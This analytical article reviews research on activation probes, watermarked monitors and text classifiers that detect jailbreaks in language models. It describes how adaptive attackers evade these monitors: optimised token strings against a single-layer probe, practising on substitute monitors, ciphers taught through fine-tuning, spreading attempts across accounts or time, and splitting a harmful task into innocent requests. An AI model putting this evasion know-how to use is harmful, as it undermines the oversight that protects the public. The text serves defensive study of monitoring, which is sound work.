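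HSF is the closest of these to an ordinary probe. It was weak on Llama-2 to begin with and caught nothing on Vicuna. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 60% of adapted attacks on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna drew a harmful answer and escaped detection, averaged over the four earlier detectors. For MTK, they estimate 17% and 13%. They multiplied the share that drew a harmful answer by the share that escaped to get these figures, which assumes the two are independent.

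MTK's results need more caution than the other detectors' failures, because one successful attack shows that a detector can fail, whereas MTK's score depends on who attacked it. Its own designers ran the attacks. They also had to use approximations, because an attacker can't calculate how a small change to the prompt would alter MTK's distance rankings. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes defences that looked strong because standard attacks couldn't make such calculations. Many of them failed once attackers found a way around the problem.

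Attackers may not need the model's weights to evade detection. They would use whatever works best, which may be an old template. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, nearly all the SAA prompts got past MTK, although they weren't designed to evade it.

Defences can also edit activations instead of raising an alarm. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) removes a component associated with jailbreaks from the activations of a model that reads both images and text. Without the defence, an attack succeeded on 79 of 100 examples. With it, an attack designed without knowledge of the defence succeeded on 12, and attacks designed with full knowledge of it succeeded on 6 to 14. This is encouraging, but each attack had to use the same image pattern for all 100 examples. An attacker who tailored the image to each request might do better.

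*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), another defence paper, reports in a note added in November that its experimental results "are not supported" because of errors in the evaluation code. Its theoretical argument doesn't depend on those results. It argues that a defence that acts only when the activations at one layer look unlike those of harmless text will miss any attack whose activations look harmless at that layer, however often the defence checks. This is true almost by definition. The practical question is whether attackers can produce such activations and still get a useful answer, and answering it takes experiments.

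Other work suggests that attackers who adapt can often evade probes. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks another activation-based detector in a white-box test and proposes a replacement. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that attackers can disguise a harmful request's activations from probes.

White-box tests describe a worst case. Users of Claude or Gemini don't have the weights, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it without a monitor. The results matter most for companies that host a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model, because attackers can experiment on the public version first. They would also matter if attacks developed on open models worked on closed ones. Neither Cunningham, Wei and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues report a white-box test of their own probes, which guard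 much larger models than Llama-2 and Vicuna.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this with two attacks that had got past Anthropic's older text classifiers. Both attacks split up the request and disguised the answer. The researchers applied them to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without either attack, 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

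Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one attack and 49% under the other.

The loss of accuracy matters more to an attacker who needs many correct answers. If a plan depends on five answers of this difficulty and errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right falls from 22% to 2.8% with the milder disguise and 0.4% with the stronger one. Attackers can improve these odds by asking again and comparing answers, but each extra attempt gives the monitor another chance to catch them.

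In the red-teaming results, an attack that passed the monitor but ruined the answers didn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, so there may have been many more ways past the monitor than the single one in the table. Counting this way is sensible if the aim is to prevent serious help, but it measures the whole system rather than the monitor's detection rate.

In tests on Llama-2, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with one version of their attack. When the attack put little weight on evading MTK, 62% of attempts produced a harmful answer and MTK caught 80%. When it put the most weight on evasion, MTK caught only 29%, but only 21% of attempts produced a harmful answer.

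The drop in performance from disguising a request may not last. The two disguises differed greatly in how much they reduced Claude's performance, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues infer that attackers can probably find others that reduce it less. A more capable model might also follow a complicated disguise with fewer mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured attacks on text classifiers, so the drop from evading a probe could be larger or smaller.

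### Hiding the monitor behind a secret key

An attacker who has the model but not the probe can train a substitute probe. Both probes learn from the same activations, so they are likely to find similar directions, and a prompt that evades one will often evade the other. In March 2026, Aremu and colleagues proposed activation watermarking to prevent this by making the direction random.

The provider uses a secret key to draw a random direction $\mathbf{w}$ for each monitored layer. It then fine-tunes the model so that the activations point towards $\mathbf{w}$ when a response breaks the rules and away from it otherwise. A penalty on changes to the model's output is meant to keep its ordinary behaviour the same. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between each activation vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ in the response and the secret direction,

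$$c_t=\frac{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_t\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

adds the values across layers, and averages over the response with more weight on later tokens. It raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

A probe is trained to detect a direction that the model already uses, so anyone who has the model can look for that direction too. A watermark adds a new direction, which an attacker can't find without the key. Guessing the direction won't work, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In a layer of width 4,096, the typical cosine between two random directions is about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

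Aremu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They compared the method with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers, and with text classifiers, including Qwen3Guard. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates | 61% | 33% | 46% |
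| Nested fictional scenarios | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Translation | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automated search, ignoring the monitor | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| Automated search, adapted to a substitute monitor | 79% | 93% | 37% |

The last row supports the basic idea. Practising against a substitute raised evasion of the ordinary probe from 75% to 93%, even though the attacker never had access to the real probe. For the watermark, the substitute used a different key, and evasion averaged only 37%. When the attacker had the right key, every selected attack evaded the monitor, so the protection seems to come from the key.

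But the same automated search evaded the watermark 68% of the time when it did not adapt to the monitor, so a sensible attacker would use that version. Based on the worst result for each monitor, the watermark reduces evasion from 93% to 68%, a much smaller drop than from 93% to 37%.

Attackers can also practise against several substitute monitors, each with a different key. Aremu and colleagues tested 1,000 candidate attacks against four substitutes and kept the 16 that escaped all of them. Six of the 16 (38%) also escaped a fifth monitor with a new key. That is about the same rate as with one substitute, so the extra keys brought no clear benefit, but with only 16 attacks the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%. The attacker can do this filtering in private, so the provider would see only the final 16 attempts.

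Unlike an ordinary probe, the watermark changes the model, which can hurt its performance. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in programming. If the key leaked, the provider would have to fine-tune the model again with a new key.

The most important limit is that the tests assume attackers never learn whether they set off the alarm. This is realistic if the provider only logs alarms and investigates later. But if the provider blocks responses, each refusal gives the attacker information about the secret direction. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the real monitor this way. Their method is therefore better suited to a company that hosts an open-weight model and reviews alarms afterwards than to one that has to stop a dangerous answer as the model writes it. Anthropic and Google already keep their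 weights and probes secret, so a key would probably add less protection for them.

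## Can alarms gathered over many exchanges reveal an attacker?

Developing a jailbreak usually takes many attempts. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts against an Anthropic system that used a probe, and found one serious vulnerability. If even a small share of such attempts raise alarms, an operator will notice the accounts behind them, but only by adding up the alarms. The operator can look for attacks in a single exchange, an account, or a batch of traffic from many accounts.

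In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack had defeated leading companies' classifiers but drew many flags while it was being developed. AISI recommended batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges. In a shorter account, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, AISI added that the test accounts were exempt from bans and that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned.

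### Counting alarms per account

Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 0.05% and a user has 2,000 harmless exchanges. If the false alarms are independent, their number $K$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so

$$P(K\ge1)=1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%, \qquad P(K\ge5)=1-e^{-1}\left(1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac16+\tfrac1{24}\right)\approx 0.4\%.$$

If an attacker makes 200 attempts and the monitor flags a fifth of them, the account accumulates about 40 alarms. Missing 80% of attempts is a poor detection rate for single exchanges, but 40 alarms still make the account conspicuous.

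Harmless users have different FPRs, which makes accumulated alarms harder to interpret. A biologist with an FPR of 1% sets off about 20 alarms in 2,000 exchanges. The table shows the results of applying four rules to a hypothetical service with a million users, including 100 attackers like the one above and 10,000 biologists like this one.

| Alarms needed to flag an account | Ordinary users flagged | Biologists flagged | Attackers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are attackers |
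|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 626,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 9,950 | 100 | 1% |
| 30 | 0 | 210 | 97 | 31% |

Flagging only accounts with at least ten alarms excludes almost every ordinary user but hardly any biologists. An operator who assumed that everyone had the average false-positive rate would conclude that ten alarms proved an account belonged to an attacker, and would be wrong about 99 of every 100 flagged accounts.

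The attacker also sets off alarms much more often, in one exchange in five compared with one in 100 for the biologist. Suppose the operator divides each account's history into blocks of 50 exchanges and flags any account with five alarms in one block. This would flag all the attackers and about 60 of the biologists. An attacker could thin out the alarms by asking harmless questions in between, but judging each account by its worst block limits how much a long innocent history can mask an attack.

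In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster. A biologist who spends an afternoon on a vaccine project may set off five alarms in 50 exchanges because all the questions concern the same pathogen. In a long conversation, the monitor may process the same innocent passage again at every turn and flag it each time. Counting such repeats as one alarm would help, as would comparing users with others in the same line of work.

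A company that builds an app on a model may send all its customers' requests through one account, so the model's provider can't always tell which person sent a request. At an FPR of 0.05%, 100,000 harmless requests a day produce 50 false alarms, and an attacker among the app's users is easy to overlook. Anthropic lets such companies attach an ID for each end user, scrambled to protect privacy, so that Anthropic can trace violations more precisely, but the IDs are optional.

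### How long to wait before acting

Intrusion detection researchers have studied the same problem. To address the base-rate problem that Axelsson described, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait after an alarm before acting on it.

Waiting lets the operator gather more evidence before suspending an account. In the invented service, the odds that a random account belongs to an attacker are about 1 to 10,000. An attacker's exchange is 400 times as likely to raise an alarm as an ordinary user's (20% against 0.05%), so one alarm raises the odds to 1 to 25, or a chance of about 4%. If the next exchange also raises an alarm, the odds become 16 to 1, or a chance of 94%. With the costs invented earlier, suspending an account is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11, so the operator should wait for the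 second alarm.

For a known biologist, the ratio is only 20. Two alarms in a row raise the chance that the user is an attacker to 4%, and three raise it to 44%, so the operator should wait for the third.

Each exchange without an alarm multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by about 0.8, so 27 of them cancel one alarm from an ordinary user. This calculation assumes that attackers attack in every exchange. They don't have to, and an attacker could cancel an alarm by asking 27 questions about recipes, so a sensible policy would limit how far exchanges without alarms can lower the odds.

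*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. It also derives a simpler "myopic" policy, because the best one is often hard to implement. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one and did better than policies often used in practice, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms. The simulations were of break-ins, so they don't establish how long a chat service should wait.

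Waiting for more alarms gives the attacker more time. If one in five attempts raises an alarm, an operator who waits for ten alarms will act after about 50 attempts. But the operator can still refuse each flagged exchange immediately and wait only before suspending an account, where a mistake does the most harm.

### Misuse that raises no alarms

Counting alarms doesn't help if every exchange looks harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) study harmful tasks that a user spreads over many innocent-looking requests. They cite fraudsters who used language models at each stage of applying for jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter is ordinary, and the fraud shows only in the whole sequence.

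Reading activations may not solve this. When Brown and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama-3-8B in two dimensions, jailbreaks lay near questions that safety-trained models refuse, but the split-up requests lay mostly near harmless questions. A two-dimensional plot leaves out a lot, so a probe might still find a difference. But if a request is identical to one a harmless user would make, no monitor can tell the two apart from that exchange alone.

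Brown and colleagues recommend "stateful" defences, which record each user's past queries and responses and block the user if the accumulated evidence suggests misuse. They consider their early results promising but find that attackers still have a considerable advantage.

*Magnet* (2026) compares three ways of using a user's history, on 336 scenarios. One detector has a language model judge each session separately, so it misses attacks that a user spreads across sessions. Another picks the highest-scoring messages from all of a user's sessions and has a language model judge them together. A probe could produce such scores with little compute, though it would be bad at picking out messages that look entirely harmless.

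The last detector, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of what the user has obtained. For each session $j$, it records a list of ones and zeros, $v_j$, with a one for each capability that the session provided. It then combines the sessions with a logical OR:

$$V=\bigvee_j v_j.$$

If a user gets a login form in one session and code for sending email in another, the user's inventory $V$ contains both. Harmless sessions in between don't remove anything from $V$, so an attacker can't hide the combination by adding them. But honest users' inventories also grow. A web developer will eventually ask for both, so the operator needs to know how often honest users accumulate the same combination.

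Pooling traffic from many users can also improve the monitor itself. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collected ten months of timestamped conversations with real users, including harmless requests and jailbreak attempts. A detector trained once gradually became outdated. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. A jailbreak unlike any before it would be harder to catch, since the detector might label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label.

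### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Looking across exchanges requires a record of them. Many business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. Safeguards for these customers judged each request separately.

Anthropic overrode these agreements with a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule partly by describing attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records each access.

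Many regulated companies still couldn't accept this, so on September 1, 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). According to its announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The announcement gives no error rates and no indication of whether these systems use probes.

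EFS entered public beta on November 23. When it detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", without prompts or responses, for the customer's security team (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The team then reviews the flagged transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

This gives the review to people who know the business. They can find out whether a colleague was running an authorised penetration test, which a reviewer at Anthropic could not easily do. They also have to deal with the false alarms, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue. The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, for instance of an employee or of someone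 who has stolen its credentials. It is a weaker check when the customer is the attacker, although only eligible organisations can use EFS.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. It looks for patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives the category and severity of each alert, but not the conversation, and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can then appeal and choose to share the relevant content. OpenAI therefore doesn't depend on the customer to report misuse, but it has to judge an alert without seeing the text that caused it.

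Counting alarms needs even less data. A provider could store an account number, a time and a probe score for each exchange, without any text. It could then notice 40 alarms in 200 attempts, but it could not check whether the alarms were false or recognise a task that someone had split into harmless parts.

### How attackers can avoid accumulating alarms

An attacker can spread attempts over several accounts. If 40 alarms are split evenly among 20 accounts, each account has only two, and about 26% of ordinary users with 2,000 exchanges have at least that many. The new accounts would still look odd at first, because two alarms in ten exchanges is a very high rate for an ordinary user. The operator can also look for shared payment details or similar prompts across accounts. Brown and colleagues' stateful defences assume a stable account, though they acknowledge that attackers may try to rotate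 accounts. A stolen account is harder to spot because it has an innocent history, so EFS looks for signs of stolen credentials as well as harmful content.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over time. How much they could hide this way depends on the length of the EFS window, which Help Net Security notes Anthropic hasn't disclosed. With a 30-day window, someone who made one attempt a day would have about six alarms in the window at any time instead of 40. But 200 attempts would take more than six months at that rate, and the provider might well have changed the monitor by then.

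An attacker can avoid the alarms by developing the attack on another model. The attackers in Aremu and colleagues' tests similarly practised on substitute monitors. Both approaches depend on how well the attack carries over, since one that needs a lot of adjustment on the real service will set off alarms there. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the user does the openly harmful part of the work on a weaker model without safeguards, so the provider of the stronger model never receives it.

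An attacker may need to use a finished jailbreak only once, and may not be the person who developed it. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the monitor 95% of the time and someone uses it to ask 20 questions. That person will set off one alarm on average, the same as an ordinary user with 2,000 harmless exchanges. If the provider or customer still has the traffic when the jailbreak is discovered, they can search it for other people who used the same method, but those people will already have their answers.

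## Does watching activations give a lasting advantage over watching text?

A finished jailbreak may not have triggered any earlier alarms, so the monitor has to recognise it from a single exchange. A probe might do this better than a text classifier because it may cost less to run, have information that isn't apparent from the text, or be harder to fool. A monitor can easily have one of these advantages without the others.

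### Cost

Probes will probably keep their compute advantage over text classifiers. A probe needs thousands of times fewer operations than even a small text classifier, and faster chips speed up both without changing the ratio much. The saving may matter less in future, though, because a cascade already keeps most traffic from reaching the larger text classifier.

Probes take more work to maintain than a text classifier, because a provider with five models needs five probes but can use one text classifier for all five. Refitting a probe can take very few examples, as Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. Their probe detects breaches of written rules, such as privacy law. It takes the average activation vector of texts that comply, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and scores new texts by how far their activations lie along the difference.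 They refitted it with ten pairs of examples on nine models, some fine-tuned in several ways, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. But a provider also has to reset the threshold, measure the false-positive rate and repeat the red-teaming, which is as much work for a small probe as for a large one.

Only someone with access to the activations can run a probe. A company that builds an app on Claude or Gemini can add its own text classifier but not its own probe.

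### Requests in cipher

To give an attacker a useful answer, the model has to decode the disguised question. A probe may be able to detect the decoded meaning in the activations, while a text classifier has to decode the question on its own.

He and colleagues tested this with five ciphers. One turns "hello" into 104_101_108_108_111, and another swaps neighbouring letters to give "ehllo". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to read and write each cipher, using ordinary conversations and examples of how the cipher works. Then they enciphered their test requests about biological weapons and ran their probes, which they had trained only on plain text.

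| Cipher | AUROC before the model learned the cipher | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Character codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters reordered by Fibonacci numbers | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letter substitution | 0.615 | 0.987 |

*Results for He and colleagues' own probe. On plain text its AUROC was 0.999.*

The paper's abstract gives an AUROC of over 98.85%, but this probe reached that on only one of the five ciphers. A small drop in AUROC can also mean a large drop in the share of attacks caught. If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs would mean that the probe caught 98% of attacks in plain text at an FPR of 1%, but only 64% to 82% in cipher.

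Still, the probe did little better than guessing while the model couldn't read a cipher, and it worked well once the model could. A separate text classifier not trained on the cipher would presumably keep scoring near the figures in the middle column, although He and colleagues tested only probes on the enciphered requests.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar result for services that let customers fine-tune a provider's model. A customer can use such a service to teach the model a cipher and then ask harmful questions in it. Probes that read the activations at the last token were accurate even on ciphers and cipher families that weren't in the training data. The signs of harm also lay along several directions in the activations, so a probe doesn't depend on finding one particular direction.

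Neither group tested attackers who knew about the probe. This is a serious gap for fine-tuning services, because a customer who can train the model to use a cipher may also be able to train it to evade the probe. He et al. cite research in which language models learned to evade activation monitors they hadn't encountered before.

Foreign languages are a milder disguise, and probes work well despite them. When He and colleagues trained their probe only on English, its AUROC was 0.9988 on English conversations and 0.9966 on conversations in other languages. Adding other languages to the training data raised the second figure only to 0.9974. The probe seems to respond to something the model represents in much the same way across languages.

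### How far the model's understanding helps

A probe relies on the understanding of the model it guards. In He and colleagues' chemical-weapons tests, the log-spaced AUROC rose from 76.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 79.0% with a 14-billion-parameter model and 80.5% with a 32-billion-parameter model. A large enough text classifier can have the same understanding. When Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared monitors that need little compute, a text classifier as large as the guarded model did best. So probes have an information advantage mostly over smaller text classifiers, and a provider willing to double its computing costs could use one as large as the guarded model instead.

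This advantage may well grow. Disguising a request used to make the model's answer noticeably worse, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research in which this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable. A model that decodes a disguise without mistakes gives the attacker a better answer, but it probably also gives the probe a clearer signal, while a small text classifier gets no help from the model's decoding.

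To explain how to make a toxic compound, the model must represent the chemistry, but it doesn't need to represent what the user intends to do with the compound. A legitimate chemist's question involves the same chemistry. The argument from understanding therefore supports probes that detect dangerous subjects more strongly than probes that try to detect bad intentions.

The argument also fails when someone splits a harmful project into ordinary requests, because the model can answer each one without inferring the overall project. A probe is limited, too, by what its model has learned. If the model hasn't learned that an obscure chemical is a precursor of a nerve agent, its activations may not show that the request is dangerous. A text classifier trained by specialists on a list of such precursors might catch it.

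### Does the probe use what is there?

Even when the activations contain the right information, a probe may rely on something else. For example, Wang and colleagues' probes had mostly learned the form of the harmful requests in their training data.

Probes can miss disguised attacks partly because they read too early a layer. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on different layers of Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to abandon its operator's instructions, and wrote some of the attacks in leetspeak ("1nj3ct" for "inject"). A probe on the first layer caught 13% of these. A probe on layer 24 caught all of them, as well as attacks disguised with synonyms, invisible spaces, added noise or base64, a standard text encoding for data. At the first layer, the model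 has done little more than register the spelling, so a probe there has the same trouble with disguises as a text classifier.

They had picked out layer 24 by taking runs in which the model obeyed the attack, replacing the activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it resisted, and letting the model continue. Doing this at layer 24 made the model resist about 92% of the time, while doing it at layers 1 to 18 had little effect. Layer 24, which had the most influence over the model's decision, was also the best for detection of the three layers they compared, with an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.888 for the first layer and 0.892 for the last.

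*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a similar contrast between probes at layers 8 and 16 of another model. The layer-8 probe had an AUROC of 0.643 for separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but 0.866 for telling two harmless collections apart, so it was largely detecting topic. The layer-16 probe was much better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones (0.933), but it also often told the two harmless collections apart (0.792).

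*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that even a few ordinary typos can disturb a probe that reads a single token position, which is one reason to combine scores over many tokens.

### Detectors that ignore the rule

Sadhu and colleagues audited whether a detector's output depends on the rule it is supposed to enforce. Each of their cases pairs a rule with a scenario. For example, the rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the scenario might describe a company that kept it for 400 days.

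The probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 areas of regulation. Removing the rule and refitting the probe gave 0.955, as did substituting a rule from an unrelated area. The probe had learned to recognise scenarios that sound like violations, which was enough to identify the violations in this collection.

They then built a test in which it wouldn't be enough. Each set has two rules and two scenarios, and every rule appears once with each verdict, as does every scenario. An invented example shows the design:

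| | Company keeps data for 400 days | Company deletes data after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule: delete within 90 days** | Violation | Compliant |
| **Rule: keep for at least 90 days** | Compliant | Violation |

Neither the rule alone nor the scenario alone predicts the verdict better than chance. On 200 such sets of four cases, the original probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. A probe trained on the new cases reached 0.67 at best, and it got all four verdicts right in only 11% of sets, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

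Text classifiers did no better. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which classify text by fixed categories of harm and are never given the rule, scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Latent Policy Guard, which is given the rule, scored 0.535. In a separate test, it identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour, its output changed in only 7% of cases.

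The exception was a general language model with 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. With reasoning, it also got all four verdicts right in about three quarters of the 40 sets.

These cases concern regulations rather than weapons, and a jailbreak monitor usually enforces one fixed policy, so ignoring the rule may do little harm in jailbreak detection. Ignoring it would matter more if a provider wanted to allow penetration testing for verified users and block the same request from everyone else. A probe that detects a general impression of wrongdoing can't make that distinction, but a text classifier with time to reason might, which is a good reason to use one in the second stage of a cascade.

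### Probes and text classifiers compared directly

He et al. fine-tuned a text classifier from the same Llama model that their probe read, and neither the classifier nor the probe was consistently better. Fomin compared his probe with a text classifier already in production and also got mixed results.

| Test | Measure | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (He and colleagues) | Log-spaced AUROC | 82.2% | 82.4% |
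| Chemical weapons (He and colleagues) | Log-spaced AUROC | 76.3% | 66.4% |
| High-stakes conversations (He and colleagues) | Log-spaced AUROC | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| Plainly harmful requests (Fomin) | Share caught | 64.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks (Fomin) | Share caught | 59.5% | 28.9% |

*In Fomin's comparison, the probe had an FPR of 3.7% and the text classifier 3.0%.*

Fomin's results are consistent with probes handling disguised requests better than text classifiers do, but a simpler explanation is that the text classifier was trained mostly on plainly harmful requests, so it was good at detecting those and poor at detecting jailbreaks. Training it on jailbreaks might have closed much of the gap.

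He et al. collected 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous pathogens or toxins in settings such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary biology tests, and the fine-tuned text classifier's performance dropped by a comparable amount.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the comparison closest to a production system, and the all-layer probe nearly matched a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They also checked how similarly the monitors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. A smaller text classifier's ranking agreed with the Haiku classifier's more than the probe's did, even though they had trained the probe to imitate the scores of a third text classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4.

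Differences like this are valuable because an attack has to get past every monitor that could stop it. Suppose that two monitors miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 1% of attacks when their misses are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same attacks. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' tests, pairing the Haiku classifier with the probe helped much more than pairing it with the smaller text classifier.

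Results on the recorded jailbreaks may somewhat overstate how well the probe works. Red-teamers probably wrote most of these jailbreaks while attacking systems guarded by text classifiers, since Anthropic's system with a probe came later. Many of the attacks would therefore be designed to fool text classifiers, and few to fool probes.

The idea of combining activation probes with text classifiers is older than these systems. In 2024, a workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reported that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers, that the two made uncorrelated errors, and that probes withstood attacks better regardless of how much access the attacker had. Later work supports the findings on accuracy and uncorrelated errors reasonably well, but the evidence on resistance to attack is much less favourable.

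### Attacks aimed at the probe

In September 2026, Wen and colleagues attacked their own layer-24 probe. They used the model's weights to search for a short string of tokens they could add to an attack to lower the probe's score while the model still obeyed the attacker. Then they tried the same string on an off-the-shelf text classifier. They set both monitors' thresholds for a false positive rate of 5%.

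| Monitor | Attacks caught without the string | Attacks caught with it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 24 | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |

The string must have exploited something specific to the probe, because a general disguise would have made the text classifier perform worse too. But this doesn't show that text classifiers resist attacks better, because Wen and colleagues never searched for a string that would fool the text classifier. Such a search might have succeeded just as well. People have often beaten text classifiers by targeting them directly, as red-teamers did with Anthropic's older ones.

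The test was also small, and its conditions differed from those of a real jailbreak. The percentages would fit a set of only 40 attacks, in which case the text classifier detected just one fewer. The attacks were prompt injections against a model with 4 billion parameters, and the attacker had access to its weights. Wen and colleagues say a similar drop should be expected for any monitor that reads a single layer, so a probe on all layers might do better.

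If the operator raised an alarm whenever either monitor did, the pair would still catch at least 60% of the altered attacks, and about 79% if their misses were independent. The combined FPR would be between 5% and 10%. An attacker who knew about both monitors could search for a string that fooled both. Low correlation on recorded attacks doesn't guarantee that this search would fail, but it does mean the attacker has to satisfy one more condition while keeping the answer useful.

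Other results support the same conclusion. The layer-16 probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. Kramár and colleagues' rewritten requests got past their selected probe more often than they got past a prompted Gemini model, though mostly because of how the probe combined its token scores.

Timm and colleagues, who red-team leading models for the research group FAR.AI, argue that activation monitors can often be harder to bypass than text filters because they are tied to the model's internal representation of what it is writing. They base this judgement partly on their red-teaming experience, and they didn't test the two kinds of monitor separately. They ran 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques against complete systems and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol,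 but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These differences are hard to attribute to probes. OpenAI described its activation classifiers as newly added in GPT-5.6, but Timm and colleagues had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either. Google says it has deployed probes against cyberattack misuse in Gemini, yet some of the universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on cyberattack requests. It is unclear whether those probes guard that version. Timm and colleagues recommend using both kinds of monitor, and the evidence that the two make different errors supports this recommendation.

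### What would make the advantage last

Keeping the model's weights secret probably protects a probe more than it protects a text classifier. All text classifiers take in the same words, so an attacker can practise on a public one and hope that the attack carries over. Practising on a probe requires the model's activations, and outsiders don't have those of Claude or Gemini. In the earlier tests where attackers successfully practised on substitute probes, they had the guarded model itself. An attacker could practise on a probe for a different, open model, but it is unclear how well the attack would then work on the guarded model's probe.

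Retraining the probe often could also help, if each new version differs enough from the last. The provider would have to train on newly discovered attacks, change layers or deliberately use different directions. Using different directions seems feasible, because Youstra and colleagues found signs of harm along several of them. Activation watermarking goes further by creating a secret direction, but it requires changing the model.

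Changes in the models could weaken probes. When Wen and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, replacing the activations at a single position changed its decision far less often, apparently because the decision was spread over many reasoning tokens. In tests where models worked as agents, a probe could still detect perfectly whether an attack was present, but probes predicting whether the model would go along with it had AUROCs of only 0.72 and 0.54. A monitor designed for short chats may therefore be reading the wrong activations when the same company releases an agent.

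The information advantage would shrink if text classifiers as capable as the guarded model became cheap enough to run on all traffic. Secrecy would stop protecting the probe if the weights leaked, since anyone could then search for attacks the way Wen and colleagues did. A company that publishes an open-weight model can include an excellent probe, but whoever runs the model can switch the probe off.
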